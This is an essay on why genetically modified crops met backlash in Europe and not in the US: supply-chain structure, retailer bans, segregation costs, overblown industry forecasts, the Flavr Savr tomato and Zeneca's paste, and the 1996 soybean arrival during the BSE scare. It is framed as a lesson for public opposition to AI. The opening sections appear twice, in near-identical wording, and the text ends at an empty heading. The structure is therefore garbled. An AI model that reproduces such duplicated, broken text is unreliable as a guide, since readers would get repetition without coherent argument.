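# Public backlash against new technologies: what the rejection of genetically modified crops shows, and whether it applies to AI

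## Genetically modified crops, their buyers, and what counts as rejection

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another organism. It is also called a GMO, for genetically modified organism. American farmers have planted GM seed on a large scale since 1996. GM varieties now account for more than 90 percent of the country's corn, soybeans and upland cotton, according to *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, a data series from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. European farmers grow almost none, and many European supermarkets have kept GM ingredients out of their own products since the late 1990s, when campaigners and much of the public turned against the crops.

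This contrast has made GM food a familiar example of a public backlash that halted a new technology, and people now cite it in arguments about whether opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same. The example is more complicated than it sounds, mainly because the people who eat GM crops are rarely the ones who decide to buy them.

### How the two main kinds work

To make a GM crop, scientists take a useful gene, attach stretches of DNA that switch it on inside a plant, and insert the combined DNA into plant cells, often using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants. They grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene and choose a line that performs well. Breeders then cross that line into varieties suited to different regions. Regulators call each successful insertion an "event" and approve events one at a time.

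Nearly all the GM crops in American fields have one or both of two traits. The first, herbicide tolerance, lets a crop survive a weedkiller. Glyphosate, the best known of these weedkillers, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Glyphosate-tolerant soybeans carry a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer can spray the whole field after the beans have come up and kill only the weeds.

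A Bt crop makes its own insecticide. It has an added gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that codes for a protein poisonous to certain insects. When a caterpillar eats the leaf, the protein attaches to the lining of its gut and opens holes in it, and the caterpillar stops feeding and dies. Many seeds now combine the two traits, and farmers planted this "stacked" seed on about 84 percent of US corn acres in 2025.

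### Why the eater saw no difference

Both are input traits, which help the farmer grow the crop. *Economic Issues in the Coexistence of Organic, Genetically Engineered, and Non-GE Crops* (Greene, Wechsler and colleagues, 2016) attributes the rapid uptake to simpler weed and pest control and to savings in time and labour. An output trait changes what the consumer gets, such as a tomato that keeps longer or an oil with a healthier mix of fats.

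Output traits have been scarce. *The Changing Face of the U.S. Grain System* (Elbehri 2007) reports that one crop with such a trait, a soybean with altered oil, covered about 10,000 acres in the United States in 2002. Elbehri, then an economist at the agriculture department, attributes the shortage mostly to the huge market for animal feed, which led seed companies to work first on traits that would sell to the farmers who supply it. He adds that worry about consumer acceptance may also have slowed work on output traits. If so, the lack of consumer benefits was partly a result of the backlash as well as a cause of it.

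Food companies also had limited interest in genetically modified ingredients. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, point out that the big seed firms worked on soybeans, corn, sugar beet and rapeseed, whereas a company such as Nestlé wanted better coffee, cacao and chicory, crops with small seed markets. Food companies also want exclusive access to new ingredients, which European rules for registering seed varieties for general sale made uncertain.

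Farmers who bought GM seed could see the weeds die, but consumers got the same oil as before, perhaps slightly cheaper. Anyone who thought GM food carried even a small risk had no other benefit to weigh against it. Refusing it also cost very little, since most European retailers charged no more for products made without GM ingredients.

### From the seed company to the shopper

A seed company includes a charge for the trait in the price of its herbicide-tolerant soybean seed. The farmer weighs that charge against cheaper weed control, grows the crop, and trucks the beans to a grain elevator, a group of silos with machinery for lifting and loading grain. The elevator buys from farms in the area and pays according to standard grades, which depend mainly on visible qualities such as cleanliness and damage. In the ordinary American trade, Elbehri writes, GM grain needs no separate handling and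 buyers pay no premium for either GM or non-GM grain, so beans from many farms end up in the same bins, trains, and barges.

Processors crush soybeans into protein meal and oil. Most of the meal feeds chickens, pigs and cattle, and animal feed is the main use of both soya and corn. The oil goes to food manufacturers, along with by-products such as lecithin, which keeps chocolate smooth. A food brand uses a little of each in a biscuit, a supermarket decides whether to stock it, and a shopper decides whether to buy it. The biscuit's packet lists the soya as an ingredient, but a packet of chicken doesn't mention the soya the bird ate.

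Hardly any shoppers, then, choose a GM product as such. Greene and colleagues report that in 2012 American farmers planted GM seed on 47 percent of the country's cropland but on only 0.6 percent of its vegetable acreage and 0.03 percent of its fruit acreage. Unlike the crops people recognise on the plate, those made into corn syrup, cooking oil and animal feed are mostly GM. In some processed foods, even a DNA test cannot distinguish GM from non-GM ingredients.

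A few people further up the supply chain make the choice. *Gorillas and the Future of Crop Biotechnology* (2013), on the farming blog Biofortified, used the expression "eight hundred pound gorilla" for companies with outsized leverage over their suppliers, including Dole, Frito-Lay, McDonald's and Walmart. A purchasing manager at such a company who removes GM soya from a recipe decides for millions of customers. Levidow and Bijman argue that the growth of own-brand lines made supermarkets more exposed to consumers' worries, since a food scare would now damage the shop as well as the manufacturer. In 1999 the largest Dutch retailers asked their own-brand suppliers to label any GM ingredient, and most of the suppliers changed their recipes instead. Shoppers had no say in that decision, and mostly never saw the labels they might have reacted to.

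The importance of this structure relative to public opinion is disputed. Retailers said they were following their customers. Nick Kalaitzandonakes of the University of Missouri and Jos Bijman tested that claim by comparing countries, as reported in CropChoice's *Food company policies affect biotech acceptance?* (2003). They found consumers about equally wary in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. But retailers' bans on GM ingredients were pervasive in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where own-brand goods had a large market share, and absent in Japan, where the share was smaller.

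Seven countries is a small sample, and other differences between British and Japanese grocers could explain the correlation. Still, similar attitudes went with very different results, which counts against the view that shoppers' attitudes settled the matter. The correlation doesn't show whether retailers would have imposed a ban if nobody had been worried, though I find it hard to see why they would.

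## Genetically modified crops, their buyers, and what counts as rejection

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another organism. It is also called a GMO, for genetically modified organism. American farmers have planted GM seed on a large scale since 1996, and GM varieties now account for more than 90 percent of the country's corn, soybeans and upland cotton, according to the US Department of Agriculture's data series *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. European farmers grow almost no GM crops, and many European supermarkets have kept GM ingredients out of their own-brand products since the late 1990s, when campaigners and much of the public turned against the crops.

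This contrast has made GM food a familiar example of a public backlash that halted a new technology, and people now cite it in arguments about whether opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same. The example is more complicated than it sounds, mainly because the people who eat GM crops are rarely the ones who decide to buy them.

### How the two main kinds work

To make a GM crop, scientists take a useful gene, attach DNA that switches it on inside a plant, and insert both into plant cells, often using a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants. They grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene and choose a line that performs well. Breeders then cross that line into varieties suited to different regions. Regulators call each successful insertion an "event" and approve events one at a time.

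Nearly all the GM crops in American fields have one or both of two traits. One is herbicide tolerance, which lets a crop survive a weedkiller. Glyphosate, the best known of these weedkillers, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Glyphosate-tolerant soybeans carry a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block, so a farmer can spray the whole field after the beans have come up and kill only the weeds.

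A Bt crop makes its own insecticide. It carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that codes for a protein poisonous to certain insects. When a caterpillar eats the leaf, the protein attaches to its gut lining and opens holes in it, and the caterpillar stops feeding and dies. Many seeds now combine the two traits. Farmers planted such "stacked" seed on about 84 percent of US corn acres in 2025.

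### Why the eater saw no difference

Herbicide tolerance and Bt are input traits, which help the farmer grow the crop. Greene, Wechsler and colleagues (2016), in *Economic Issues in the Coexistence of Organic, Genetically Engineered, and Non-GE Crops*, attribute farmers' adoption to simpler weed and pest control and savings in time and labour. Output traits change the product the consumer gets, for instance by making a tomato keep longer or giving an oil a healthier mix of fats.

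Output traits have been scarce. One that reached American fields, a soybean with altered oil, covered about 10,000 acres in 2002, according to *The Changing Face of the U.S. Grain System* (Elbehri 2007), a report for the agriculture department. Elbehri attributes the shortage mostly to the huge market for animal feed, which led seed companies to focus first on traits they could sell to the farmers who supply it. He adds that worry about consumer acceptance may also have slowed work on output traits. If so, the lack of consumer benefits is partly a result of the backlash as well as a cause of it.

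Food companies had only limited interest in altered ingredients anyway. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, point out that the big seed firms worked on soybeans, corn, sugar beet and rapeseed, whereas a company such as Nestlé wanted better coffee, cacao and chicory, which have small seed markets. Food companies also want exclusive access to a new ingredient, but European rules for registering seed varieties for general sale made that uncertain.

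Farmers who bought the seed could see the benefit when their weeds died, but consumers got the same oil as before, perhaps slightly cheaper. Consumers who thought GM food carried even a small risk had no benefit to weigh against it. Avoiding it also cost them very little, since most retailers in northern Europe charged no more for products without GM ingredients.

### From the seed company to the shopper

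Seed companies charge extra for the trait in herbicide-tolerant soybean seed, and farmers weigh that charge against easier weed control. After harvest, a farmer trucks the beans to a grain elevator, a facility that stores and loads grain. The elevator buys from surrounding farms and pays according to standard grades, which depend mainly on visible qualities such as cleanliness and damage. Elbehri writes that GM crops in the ordinary American trade need no separate handling and earn no premium, so beans from many farms end up in the same bins, trains, and barges.

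A processor crushes the soybeans into protein meal and oil. Most of the meal feeds chickens, pigs and cattle. The oil goes to food manufacturers, along with by-products such as lecithin, which keeps chocolate smooth. A food brand uses a little oil and lecithin in a biscuit, a supermarket decides whether to stock it, and a shopper buys the biscuit or a chicken breast. The biscuit's packet lists soy as an ingredient, but the chicken's packet doesn't mention it.

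Hardly anyone in a shop, then, knowingly chooses a GM product. Greene and colleagues report that in 2012 American farmers planted GM seed on 47 percent of the country's cropland but on only 0.6 percent of its vegetable acreage and 0.03 percent of its fruit acreage. The crops made into corn syrup, cooking oil and animal feed are mostly GM, while those that people recognise on the plate mostly are not. In some processed foods, even a DNA test cannot detect the added gene.

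A few people further up the supply chain decide whether to use GM ingredients. The farming blog Biofortified's *Gorillas and the Future of Crop Biotechnology* (2013) used the expression "eight hundred pound gorilla" for companies with outsized economic leverage, including Dole, Frito-Lay, McDonald's and Walmart. A purchasing manager at such a company who removes GM soya from a recipe decides for millions of customers. Supermarkets have a particular reason to care about recipes because they sell many products under their own name. Levidow and Bijman argue that the growth of these own-brand lines made retailers more vulnerable to consumers' worries by giving them more responsibility for quality. When the largest Dutch retailers asked their own-brand suppliers in 1999 to label any GM ingredient, most of the suppliers changed their recipes instead, and few Dutch shoppers ever saw the labels.

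How much this structure mattered compared with public opinion is disputed. Retailers said they were following their customers. Nick Kalaitzandonakes of the University of Missouri and Jos Bijman tested that claim by comparing countries, according to CropChoice's *Food company policies affect biotech acceptance?* (2003). They found similar consumer attitudes in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. But retailers' bans on GM ingredients were widespread in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where own-brand goods had a large market share, and absent in Japan, where their share was smaller.

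Seven countries is a small sample, and the correlation cannot rule out the effect of other differences between British and Japanese grocers. It still counts against the view that shoppers' attitudes settled the matter, since countries with similar attitudes had very different results. But it doesn't show whether any retailer would have adopted a ban if nobody had been worried. The sociologist Rachel Schurman reached a compatible conclusion by another route in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), which treats the structure of the food industry as a primary reason why the campaign against GM crops worked in Western Europe.

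### Why keeping harvests apart is expensive

A buyer who refuses GM soya needs a non-GM supply. That requires segregation, which means keeping the two kinds apart from field to factory, with testing and records.

Grain elevators make their money by handling large volumes at thin margins and blending loads of different quality to meet a grade. An operator who promises non-GM beans has to give up some of that blending, clean out the equipment or set aside separate days for each kind, and test truckloads at harvest while other trucks wait. Some bins will stand half empty because nothing else may go into them. Elbehri cites an analysis of specialty corn in which such indirect costs, mainly lost margins and idle storage, made up more than half of the total.

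The cost of keeping non-GM crops separate depends largely on how much stray GM grain the buyer will accept. If the limit is between 1 and 5 percent, an elevator can usually keep the crops apart by handling them on separate days and cleaning its equipment. At 1 percent, buyers tend to contract directly with growers and send in outside auditors. Below half a percent, the beans travel in sealed containers loaded on or near the farm. One estimate that Elbehri reproduces, for non-GM wheat, puts the cost at 1.45 cents a bushel (about 27 kilograms) with a 5 percent limit and 3.36 cents with a 1 percent limit. Another, for non-GM canola at 1 percent, is 60 cents. These estimates differ so much that neither deserves much weight alone, but studies generally agree that stricter limits cost more.

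Failing to meet a buyer's requirements can cost more than the handling. Specialty corn that tests a point low on oil loses part of its premium, but a buyer may send back a whole non-GM shipment because it contains 1 percent GM material. Mixing can also extend the loss to the rest of the crop in storage. In 2002, inspectors in Nebraska found corn left over from the previous season growing in a soybean field. The biotechnology firm ProdiGene had engineered the corn to produce a pharmaceutical. The authorities quarantined the 500 bushels of soybeans harvested from the field and the 500,000 bushels in the local elevator.

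Farmers want payment for the extra work and risk of growing non-GM crops. Greene and colleagues found that farmers who sold soybeans into the separate non-GM market in 2012 reported an average premium of $2.50 a bushel, about 18 percent of the average soybean price. Only the specialty chain pays for segregation unless an important market refuses a GM crop. In that case, Elbehri notes, the ordinary bulk system pays as well, because handlers must keep the unwanted grain out of shipments to that market. One large buyer's refusal can therefore change which crops are worth planting in another country.

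### Four things that people call rejection

The word "rejection" runs together four events that involve different people and leave different evidence.

People can express hostile opinions to pollsters without giving anything up. Researchers in Europe can seldom check those opinions against behaviour, because shoppers there find almost no GM food on sale. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* raises this problem about most of the survey evidence.

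In the strict sense, consumers reject a GM product when they know it is GM and leave it on the shelf for that reason. Sales records can show this only if the product is on sale, carries a label that people notice, and sits near a comparable alternative.

Companies can also withdraw a product before shoppers have refused it, often because they fear rejection. This is called pre-emptive withdrawal. *Cell-cultured meat* (Mohorčich and Reese, 2019), a study of what the GM case implies for meat grown from cells, gives the American GM potato as an example. Restaurant chains told growers that they feared campaigns about their french fries. The study concludes that small campaigns aimed at vulnerable companies achieved more than broad shifts in public opinion. *Rethinking the Regulation of Bioengineered Crops*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank in Washington, argues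 that major producers and retailers, not consumers, rejected labelled GM food in Europe. That is hard to test, because shoppers had little GM food left to refuse once retailers had removed it.

The last kind of rejection is a government ban on growing, importing or selling a crop. A government can get the same effect without a ban by approving none.

One form of rejection can occur without the others. In *Sustainable Food and Farming*, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg (2023), who strongly favors modern farm science, compares GM crops with three older targets of public disapproval: the high-yielding "Green Revolution" seeds of the 1960s, industrial farming, and synthetic farm chemicals. He writes that governments joined the resistance only to GM crops, and he attributes this to timing. Critics of the older methods arrived after farmers had come to rely on them, while opposition to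 GM seed began before most farmers had tried it. If he is right, the strength of public feeling does not reliably predict what governments will do.

### Four ways it can end for a crop

What happens to a crop commercially is a separate matter again. There are four broad possibilities, and GM crops provide an example of each.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | A law or a regulator keeps the crop out | Growing GM crops in the fifteen EU countries that had banned it by 2015 |
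| Withdrawn | The crop is legal, but companies stop selling or buying it | The first GM potatoes in the United States |
| Confined to uses shoppers do not see | The crop sells as animal feed or as an industrial raw material, while companies keep it out of food on the shelf | Imported GM soya in European animal feed |
| Widely adopted | Farmers plant it routinely and the trade makes no effort to keep it apart | US soybeans, 96 percent herbicide-tolerant in 2025 |

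The EU imports many GM crops that its farmers do not grow, although people often say that Europe banned GM food. *Consumer transparency in the production chain for plant varieties*, an article on EU rules, reports that EU farmers grow only one GM event, a Bt maize, in Spain and Portugal. Yet the EU has approved 108 events for import as food and 109 as feed, and traders import large quantities.

The line between the last two rows is also blurred. American soybeans, too, go mainly into feed and oil, where few consumers notice them. But American food companies put GM oil and syrup into ordinary groceries, whereas European ones mostly took such ingredients out. Mohorčich and Reese observe that even in the United States, companies were much more likely to drop GM products that people eat directly than those meant for processing or for animals. Wide adoption of GM crops has so far depended on their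 being hard for consumers to notice.

Members of the public form opinions and choose what to buy, but they don't directly control what companies stock or what governments permit. Yet campaigners, and many of the companies they worry, act as though public hostility will eventually decide both. How far can hostile opinion and shoppers' refusal to buy cause companies to withdraw a technology and governments to ban it?

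## What the industry expected, and the first products on sale, 1973 to 1996

The first GM foods went on sale in Western shops about twenty years after genetic engineering began. In 1973 the Californian scientists Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen put genes from other organisms, including a toad, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Scientists were the first to raise worries about safety. The biochemist Paul Berg had joined the DNA of two viruses in 1972 but chose not to put the result into bacteria, because he feared the bacteria might spread to people. In 1975 he brought about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors together at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where they drew up voluntary rules for containing such experiments.

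Boyer started Genentech in 1976 to make medicines with altered bacteria. By 1982 there were just over 100 biotechnology start-ups (Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). Two events in 1980 encouraged investors. In June the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that an inventor could patent a living organism. In October Genentech sold a million shares at $35 each, and buyers bid the price up to $89 within hours, although the company had no products on sale.

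### What the founders promised

The start-ups that turned to farming made large promises and expected to deliver on them soon. David Padwa, who had made his first fortune in computers, raised $55 million for a firm called Agrigenetics, and reporters wrote that it would have "miracle crops" within five years. Martin Apple of the International Plant Research Institute told the *New York Times* that his company would make pork chops grow on trees. He meant plants with the nutrients of a pork chop and wanted a correction, but his chairman thought the quotation was great publicity. In 1984 Mary-Dell Chilton, who had left university research for the Swiss chemical company Ciba-Geigy, predicted that within three years her field would be able to do "anything that our imaginations will get us to".

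Mohorčich takes these remarks from *Lords of the Harvest* (2001), a history by the journalist Daniel Charles, who may well have picked the most colourful. More cautious people also expected a great deal. *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, listed plants that would resist insects and disease, grow in harsh conditions, make their own nitrogen fertiliser or be more nutritious. It added that traits governed by many genes, such as tolerance of salty soil, might be decades away.

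Companies and foundations also promised to feed the poor. According to a National Academies Press volume, Howard Schneiderman, a Monsanto executive, wrote in *Science* in 1985 that scientists could engineer cassava, a staple root crop in the tropics, to contain more protein and less cyanide. The Rockefeller Foundation was already paying for work on a yellow rice that would supply vitamin A.

Many of the scientists thought of themselves as environmentalists, and they expected altered plants to replace farm chemicals. Pam Marrone, a former Monsanto researcher, recalled the chief executive telling her that the company was in biotechnology because a dangerous insecticide had put him off chemicals for good. *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow, 2009) describes how European officials and the industry promoted GM crops from the 1980s as a clean technology that would cut the use of sprays.

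Yet chemical companies paid for most of the research. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, estimated in *Biotechnology and the future of world agriculture* (1991) that Monsanto and Du Pont together spent $390 million a year on biotechnology, against $5 million to $10 million at a typical start-up. Only four of the original start-ups were still among the 25 biggest spenders on farm biotechnology. In 1988, critics quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment worried that firms owning both seeds and chemicals would favour crops that tolerated their own weedkillers. Monsanto, which made the weedkiller glyphosate, later sold a soybean that tolerated it.

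### The forecasts beside the outcome

The Office of Technology Assessment also reprinted an analysis of when each altered crop would probably go on sale. The table compares some of those dates with the outcomes, which come mainly from Mohorčich.

| Crop | Expected on sale | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1988 | On sale in the United States from 1994 to 1997 |
| Potatoes | 1989 | Sold briefly in the United States in the later 1990s |
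| Rapeseed | 1991 | On the market from 1996 |
| Rice | 1991 | Still not a commercial GM crop in the United States in 2018 |
| Corn and soybeans | 1992 | On the market from 1996 |
| Wheat | 1992 | Still not a commercial GM crop in the United States in 2018 |

Every forecast date was too early, by four years for corn and soybeans and by six for tomatoes. These delays came before the European backlash, so hostile buyers did not cause them, though such buyers may help explain the absence of modified wheat and the disappearance of modified potatoes.

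The Office of Technology Assessment blamed limited scientific knowledge first. Biologists knew far less about plants than about animals and microbes, and had cloned only a few important plant genes. The soil bacterium used to carry new genes into tobacco and tomatoes worked poorly on cereals, the crops with the largest acreage.

It ranked uncertain regulation second. Companies did not know what the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency would require before a field test. A firm that missed the planting season by a month could lose a year, which could halve a product's lifetime profit. Consumer acceptance appeared only as one item in a list of things commercial success would depend on.

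The sales forecasts were further off. World seed sales in the late 1980s were between $30 billion and $60 billion a year. In July 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that some analysts thought GM seed could raise the total to between $150 billion and $180 billion by 1990, while others expected growth of about 5 percent a year. The higher forecast required the market to grow at least two and a half times in about two years, with no GM seed yet on sale. Farmers in China planted the first commercial GM crop, a virus-resistant tobacco, in 1992.

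By 1999 the market for GM farm and food products was worth just over $4 billion, according to *Reengineered crops will change the way the world feeds, clothes, and heals*, an article on the website of IATP, a farm-policy institute. That figure covers only GM products and the 1988 forecast covers all seed, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain. GRAIN called many of the industry's figures "wild exaggerations" at the time, though it agreed that the potential market was enormous. Some of the market that people later said the backlash had destroyed would never have existed, at least not as soon as forecast.

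### Opposition before there was anything to buy

Opponents organised early. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered Harvard University's plan for a genetic engineering laboratory. Mohorčich cites a study by Rae Goodell, who found from later interviews that the councillors soon gave up on the technical questions and instead asked whether the matter was important enough for the city to act. They took the size of the dispute among scientists as evidence that it was.

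The best-known American opponent was Jeremy Rifkin, an activist radicalised by the Vietnam War. He co-wrote *Who Should Play God?* (1977), an attack on genetic engineering that sold well. In 1983 his Foundation on Economic Trends sued the National Institutes of Health, which had approved the first outdoor test of an engineered organism. University of California scientists had removed a gene from a bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and they wanted to spray it on potato plants. A federal judge halted the test in 1984, and an appeals court upheld the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Researchers sprayed such bacteria on Californian strawberries and potatoes in 1987, and vandals uprooted some of the plants.

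Rifkin's next target was a growth hormone for dairy cows. Cows make the hormone naturally, but extra injections raise their milk yield, and companies had learned to produce it in altered bacteria. Between 1986 and 1992, he wrote to a dozen large supermarket chains, asking them to state their policy on the record, and told them of an unpublished paper on the hormone's supposed health risks. Safeway, Kroger and several other chains, along with the food companies Kraft, Borden and Dannon, publicly declared that they would not sell or make dairy products with milk from treated cows. They did so before 1994, when American farmers could first use the hormone commercially. Chinese growers likewise dropped the altered variety of tobacco between 1995 and 1997, after cigarette makers worried that smokers would refuse it.

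In Europe the early fight was over patents. The European Commission proposed in 1988 to extend patent rights to biotechnological inventions, and campaigners opposed it with the slogan "No Patents on Life". In 1995 the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 240 votes to 188, but accepted an amended version two years later.

These campaigns influenced judges, retailers and legislators, but American public opinion hardly changed. One reason is that the arguments had little to do with daily life. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000), a Rutgers University study, describes biotechnology as an abstract idea with little practical relevance to much of the public, and predicts that opinions will harden once people face a real choice in a shop. Few people had such a choice before 1994. Activists spent much of the 1980s developing their arguments with one another at international conferences,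 and the patent dispute was about legal rights that no shopper would exercise.

Some of the first products were medical. By the early 1990s, genetically altered microbes made most of the insulin that diabetics used, and patients could see what it was for. The USDA Economic Research Service observed that the public had received medical uses better than farm uses.

The calm was less complete than it looked. Pollsters asked few questions on the subject before 1994, so it is unclear what Americans thought in 1985. In Europe, surveys showed optimism about biotechnology falling quickly from 1991, according to the political scientist Thomas Bernauer, whom Mohorčich quotes. Rachel Schurman and William Munro write in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) that many industry executives dismissed critics as "neo-Luddites" and thought that regulation and public education would deal with them.

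### What the 73 percent had agreed to

In a 1995 survey, 73 percent of Americans said they were willing to buy GM produce that resisted insects, which seemed to prove the executives right. The International Food Information Council, which the food industry funds, asked about the same kind of product in 1997 and 1999. Its question, which Mohorčich and Reese reproduce, was how likely people would be, "all things being equal", to buy produce such as tomatoes or potatoes that "had been modified by biotechnology to be protected from insect damage" and needed fewer pesticide applications. In 1999, 77 percent chose very likely or somewhat likely over not too likely or not at all likely, according to a lecture published by the BCPC (1999), a British crop-protection body.

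That wording makes agreement easy because it offers the buyer a benefit, fewer pesticides, and removes any other reason to refuse. It also describes a fresh vegetable, whereas most GM food would turn out to be oil and syrup. In a 1994 poll in Mohorčich's collection, only 38 percent of Americans said they would keep using a product without worrying if they learned that one they often used "was being genetically engineered", while 55 percent said they would look for another brand or stop buying that kind of product. This question is loaded in the opposite direction, since it hints that there is something to worry about. Most respondents had probably given the subject little thought and were influenced by how the question was worded.

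European results varied much more. According to Mohorčich's table, 63 percent of respondents in the United Kingdom said in the 1995 survey that they would buy the insect-resistant produce, against 30 percent in Germany and 22 percent in Austria. The BCPC lecture gives higher figures, with half or more of consumers in every European country except Austria willing to buy a GM product. Both cite the same article, so they may be reporting different questions from it. That article, *Consumer acceptance of biotechnology* (Hoban, 1997), argued that consumers' willingness to buy would depend on whether the industry was willing to educate them.

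### The Flavr Savr tomato

The first GM food sold in an industrialised country, the Flavr Savr tomato, was a better test of public reaction than any survey. Tomatoes soften as they ripen, partly because an enzyme breaks down pectin, which stiffens the walls of plant cells. Growers who supply distant shops therefore pick the fruit green and firm and turn it red with ethylene gas, but it loses some flavour. Calgene, a Californian start-up, inserted a reversed copy of the enzyme's gene, which interferes with the plant's own copy so that the fruit makes much less of the enzyme. The company hoped to leave the tomatoes on the vine until they tasted good and still ship them across the country.

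The US Food and Drug Administration finished its review in May 1994. It found the tomato as safe as conventionally bred ones and required no special label. Calgene still put a sticker on the wrapper identifying the tomato as genetically engineered, supplied shops with brochures explaining how it was made, and printed a free telephone number for questions on the packet. Some chefs had announced a boycott in 1992, and Rifkin campaigned against the tomato, but Mohorčich and Reese report that it remained in demand.

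Calgene had trouble growing and shipping the tomato. The new gene kept the fruit from rotting, but the ripe fruit was still too soft for machines to pick reliably. Calgene had also put the gene into an old variety, to avoid infringing other breeders' rights in better ones. Belinda Martineau, who worked on the tomato at Calgene, recorded in *First Fruit* (2001) that it yielded only a quarter to half as many boxes per acre as growers normally got, and that only half of the tomatoes were big enough to sell at a premium. The staff knew more about genes than about fruit, and they packed some trucks so badly that workers had to clear out much of the load "by shovel", as Bill Hiatt, the company's former head of research, told the *New York Times*.

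A 2016 retrospective in the trade magazine *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* put the cost of producing Calgene's tomato at $10 a pound, while shops charged $1.99. The tomato never made a profit. Monsanto bought Calgene in 1997, mainly for its patents, and production stopped.

Consumers did not cause that failure. The sales show that a plain label and a hostile campaign did not drive buyers away, but those buyers were paying about a fifth of what the tomato cost to produce. Whether enough people would have paid the full cost is unknown.

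### Zeneca's tomato paste

The British company Zeneca used a similar gene but chose a better product for it. Zeneca started with a tomato variety that breeders had already adapted to machine picking, and the altered fruit was firmer than its parent. Growers and processors in California turned the crop into paste, which is sold in cans and cannot bruise. The paste cost less to make than ordinary paste, and shoppers paid about 20 percent less for it.

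Zeneca prepared carefully for the launch, spending a long time talking to British journalists and finding partners in the grocery trade. Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling the tomato paste in 1996. The law did not require a label, but the red cans were labelled as containing genetically altered tomatoes. Advertisements invited shoppers to "taste the future".

Accounts of how well the paste sold differ a little. Charles writes that it outsold every competitor through the summer of 1996. Pat Thomas (2016), in *20 years ago today*, says only that it outsold conventional paste for a while in many places. She wrongly describes it as a Flavr Savr product. But she directs a group that campaigns against GM food and had reason to play down the paste's sales, so her agreement that it sold well is some evidence that it did.

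Thomas puts total sales at more than 1.8 million cans between 1996 and early 1999, or about 600,000 a year. Britain had roughly 24 million households, so more than nine in ten never bought a can. The product sold well in two supermarket chains until sales fell in 1998, and they dropped it the following year.

The lower price makes the result harder to interpret. Some buyers may have been curious about the technology, some indifferent, and others mildly put off but glad to save a few pence. Sales figures for a single product at a single discount cannot separate these groups. They do show that British shoppers did not refuse GM food as soon as they could recognise it, because many bought the labelled cans for two years.

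Mohorčich concludes from the two tomatoes that promoting a product's benefits works better than answering fears about it. Two products are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when one sold far below cost and the other at a discount. Both products were labelled and offered shoppers a benefit, better flavour in Calgene's case and a lower price in Zeneca's. Monsanto's soybeans, which reached European ports in late 1996, had no label and no benefit that shoppers could notice.

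## How Europe turned against the crops, 1996 to 1999

Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans reached Europe during a food scandal. In March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the British health minister, announced that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The most likely source was beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. European regulators cleared the soybeans for import that spring, and the first shipments arrived in the autumn.

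Many of the officials who now said GM food was safe had said the same about beef, though BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Mohorčich quotes a woman in north London who said in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." France had its own scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. Bonny (2003) argues in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* that these affairs had convinced many people that companies and officials would overlook a health risk to protect economic or political interests.

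American grain handlers made matters worse by mixing the GM beans with ordinary ones, as usual, so European food makers could not tell which of their products contained them. Zeneca, which was then selling its labelled GM tomato paste in British supermarkets, had warned Monsanto against sending unlabelled beans. British shoppers had accepted GM food before. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, mentions a "vegetarian" cheese, on sale since the early 1990s, made with an enzyme from genetically altered yeast. Neither the cheese nor the tomato paste attracted sustained criticism. The soya was different because it went into many processed foods and shoppers could not avoid it by reading the packet. The EU did not adopt its first labelling rule for GM food until 1997.

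Campaigners now had a concrete grievance, and new allies joined them. In Britain, environmental groups worked alongside the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, the Consumers' Association and the Vegetarian Society. In France, a farmers' union and opponents of globalisation joined Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Bonny notes that the fight over GM food also restored the finances and standing of Greenpeace's French branch, which had been short of money and losing ground. She accepts that members felt strongly about the issue, but the success gave campaign groups a reason to keep putting resources into it.

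In April 1997 Austrian campaigners asked voters to sign a petition against GM food and plants. They hoped for about 400,000 signatures and got more than 1.2 million in five days, according to IATP's *In Europe, Consumers Think Twice*. That was about a fifth of the electorate.

Two months earlier, Scottish scientists had announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult animal. The first headlines were admiring, but within a day newspapers were writing of "Hitler's dream", and within three days the coverage had turned to eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, thinks that such coverage leaves lasting images in people's minds, though he does not claim that readers simply absorb what they read. Dolly had no connection with soybeans, and we can only guess how much she affected opinion about them.

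### What the critics objected to

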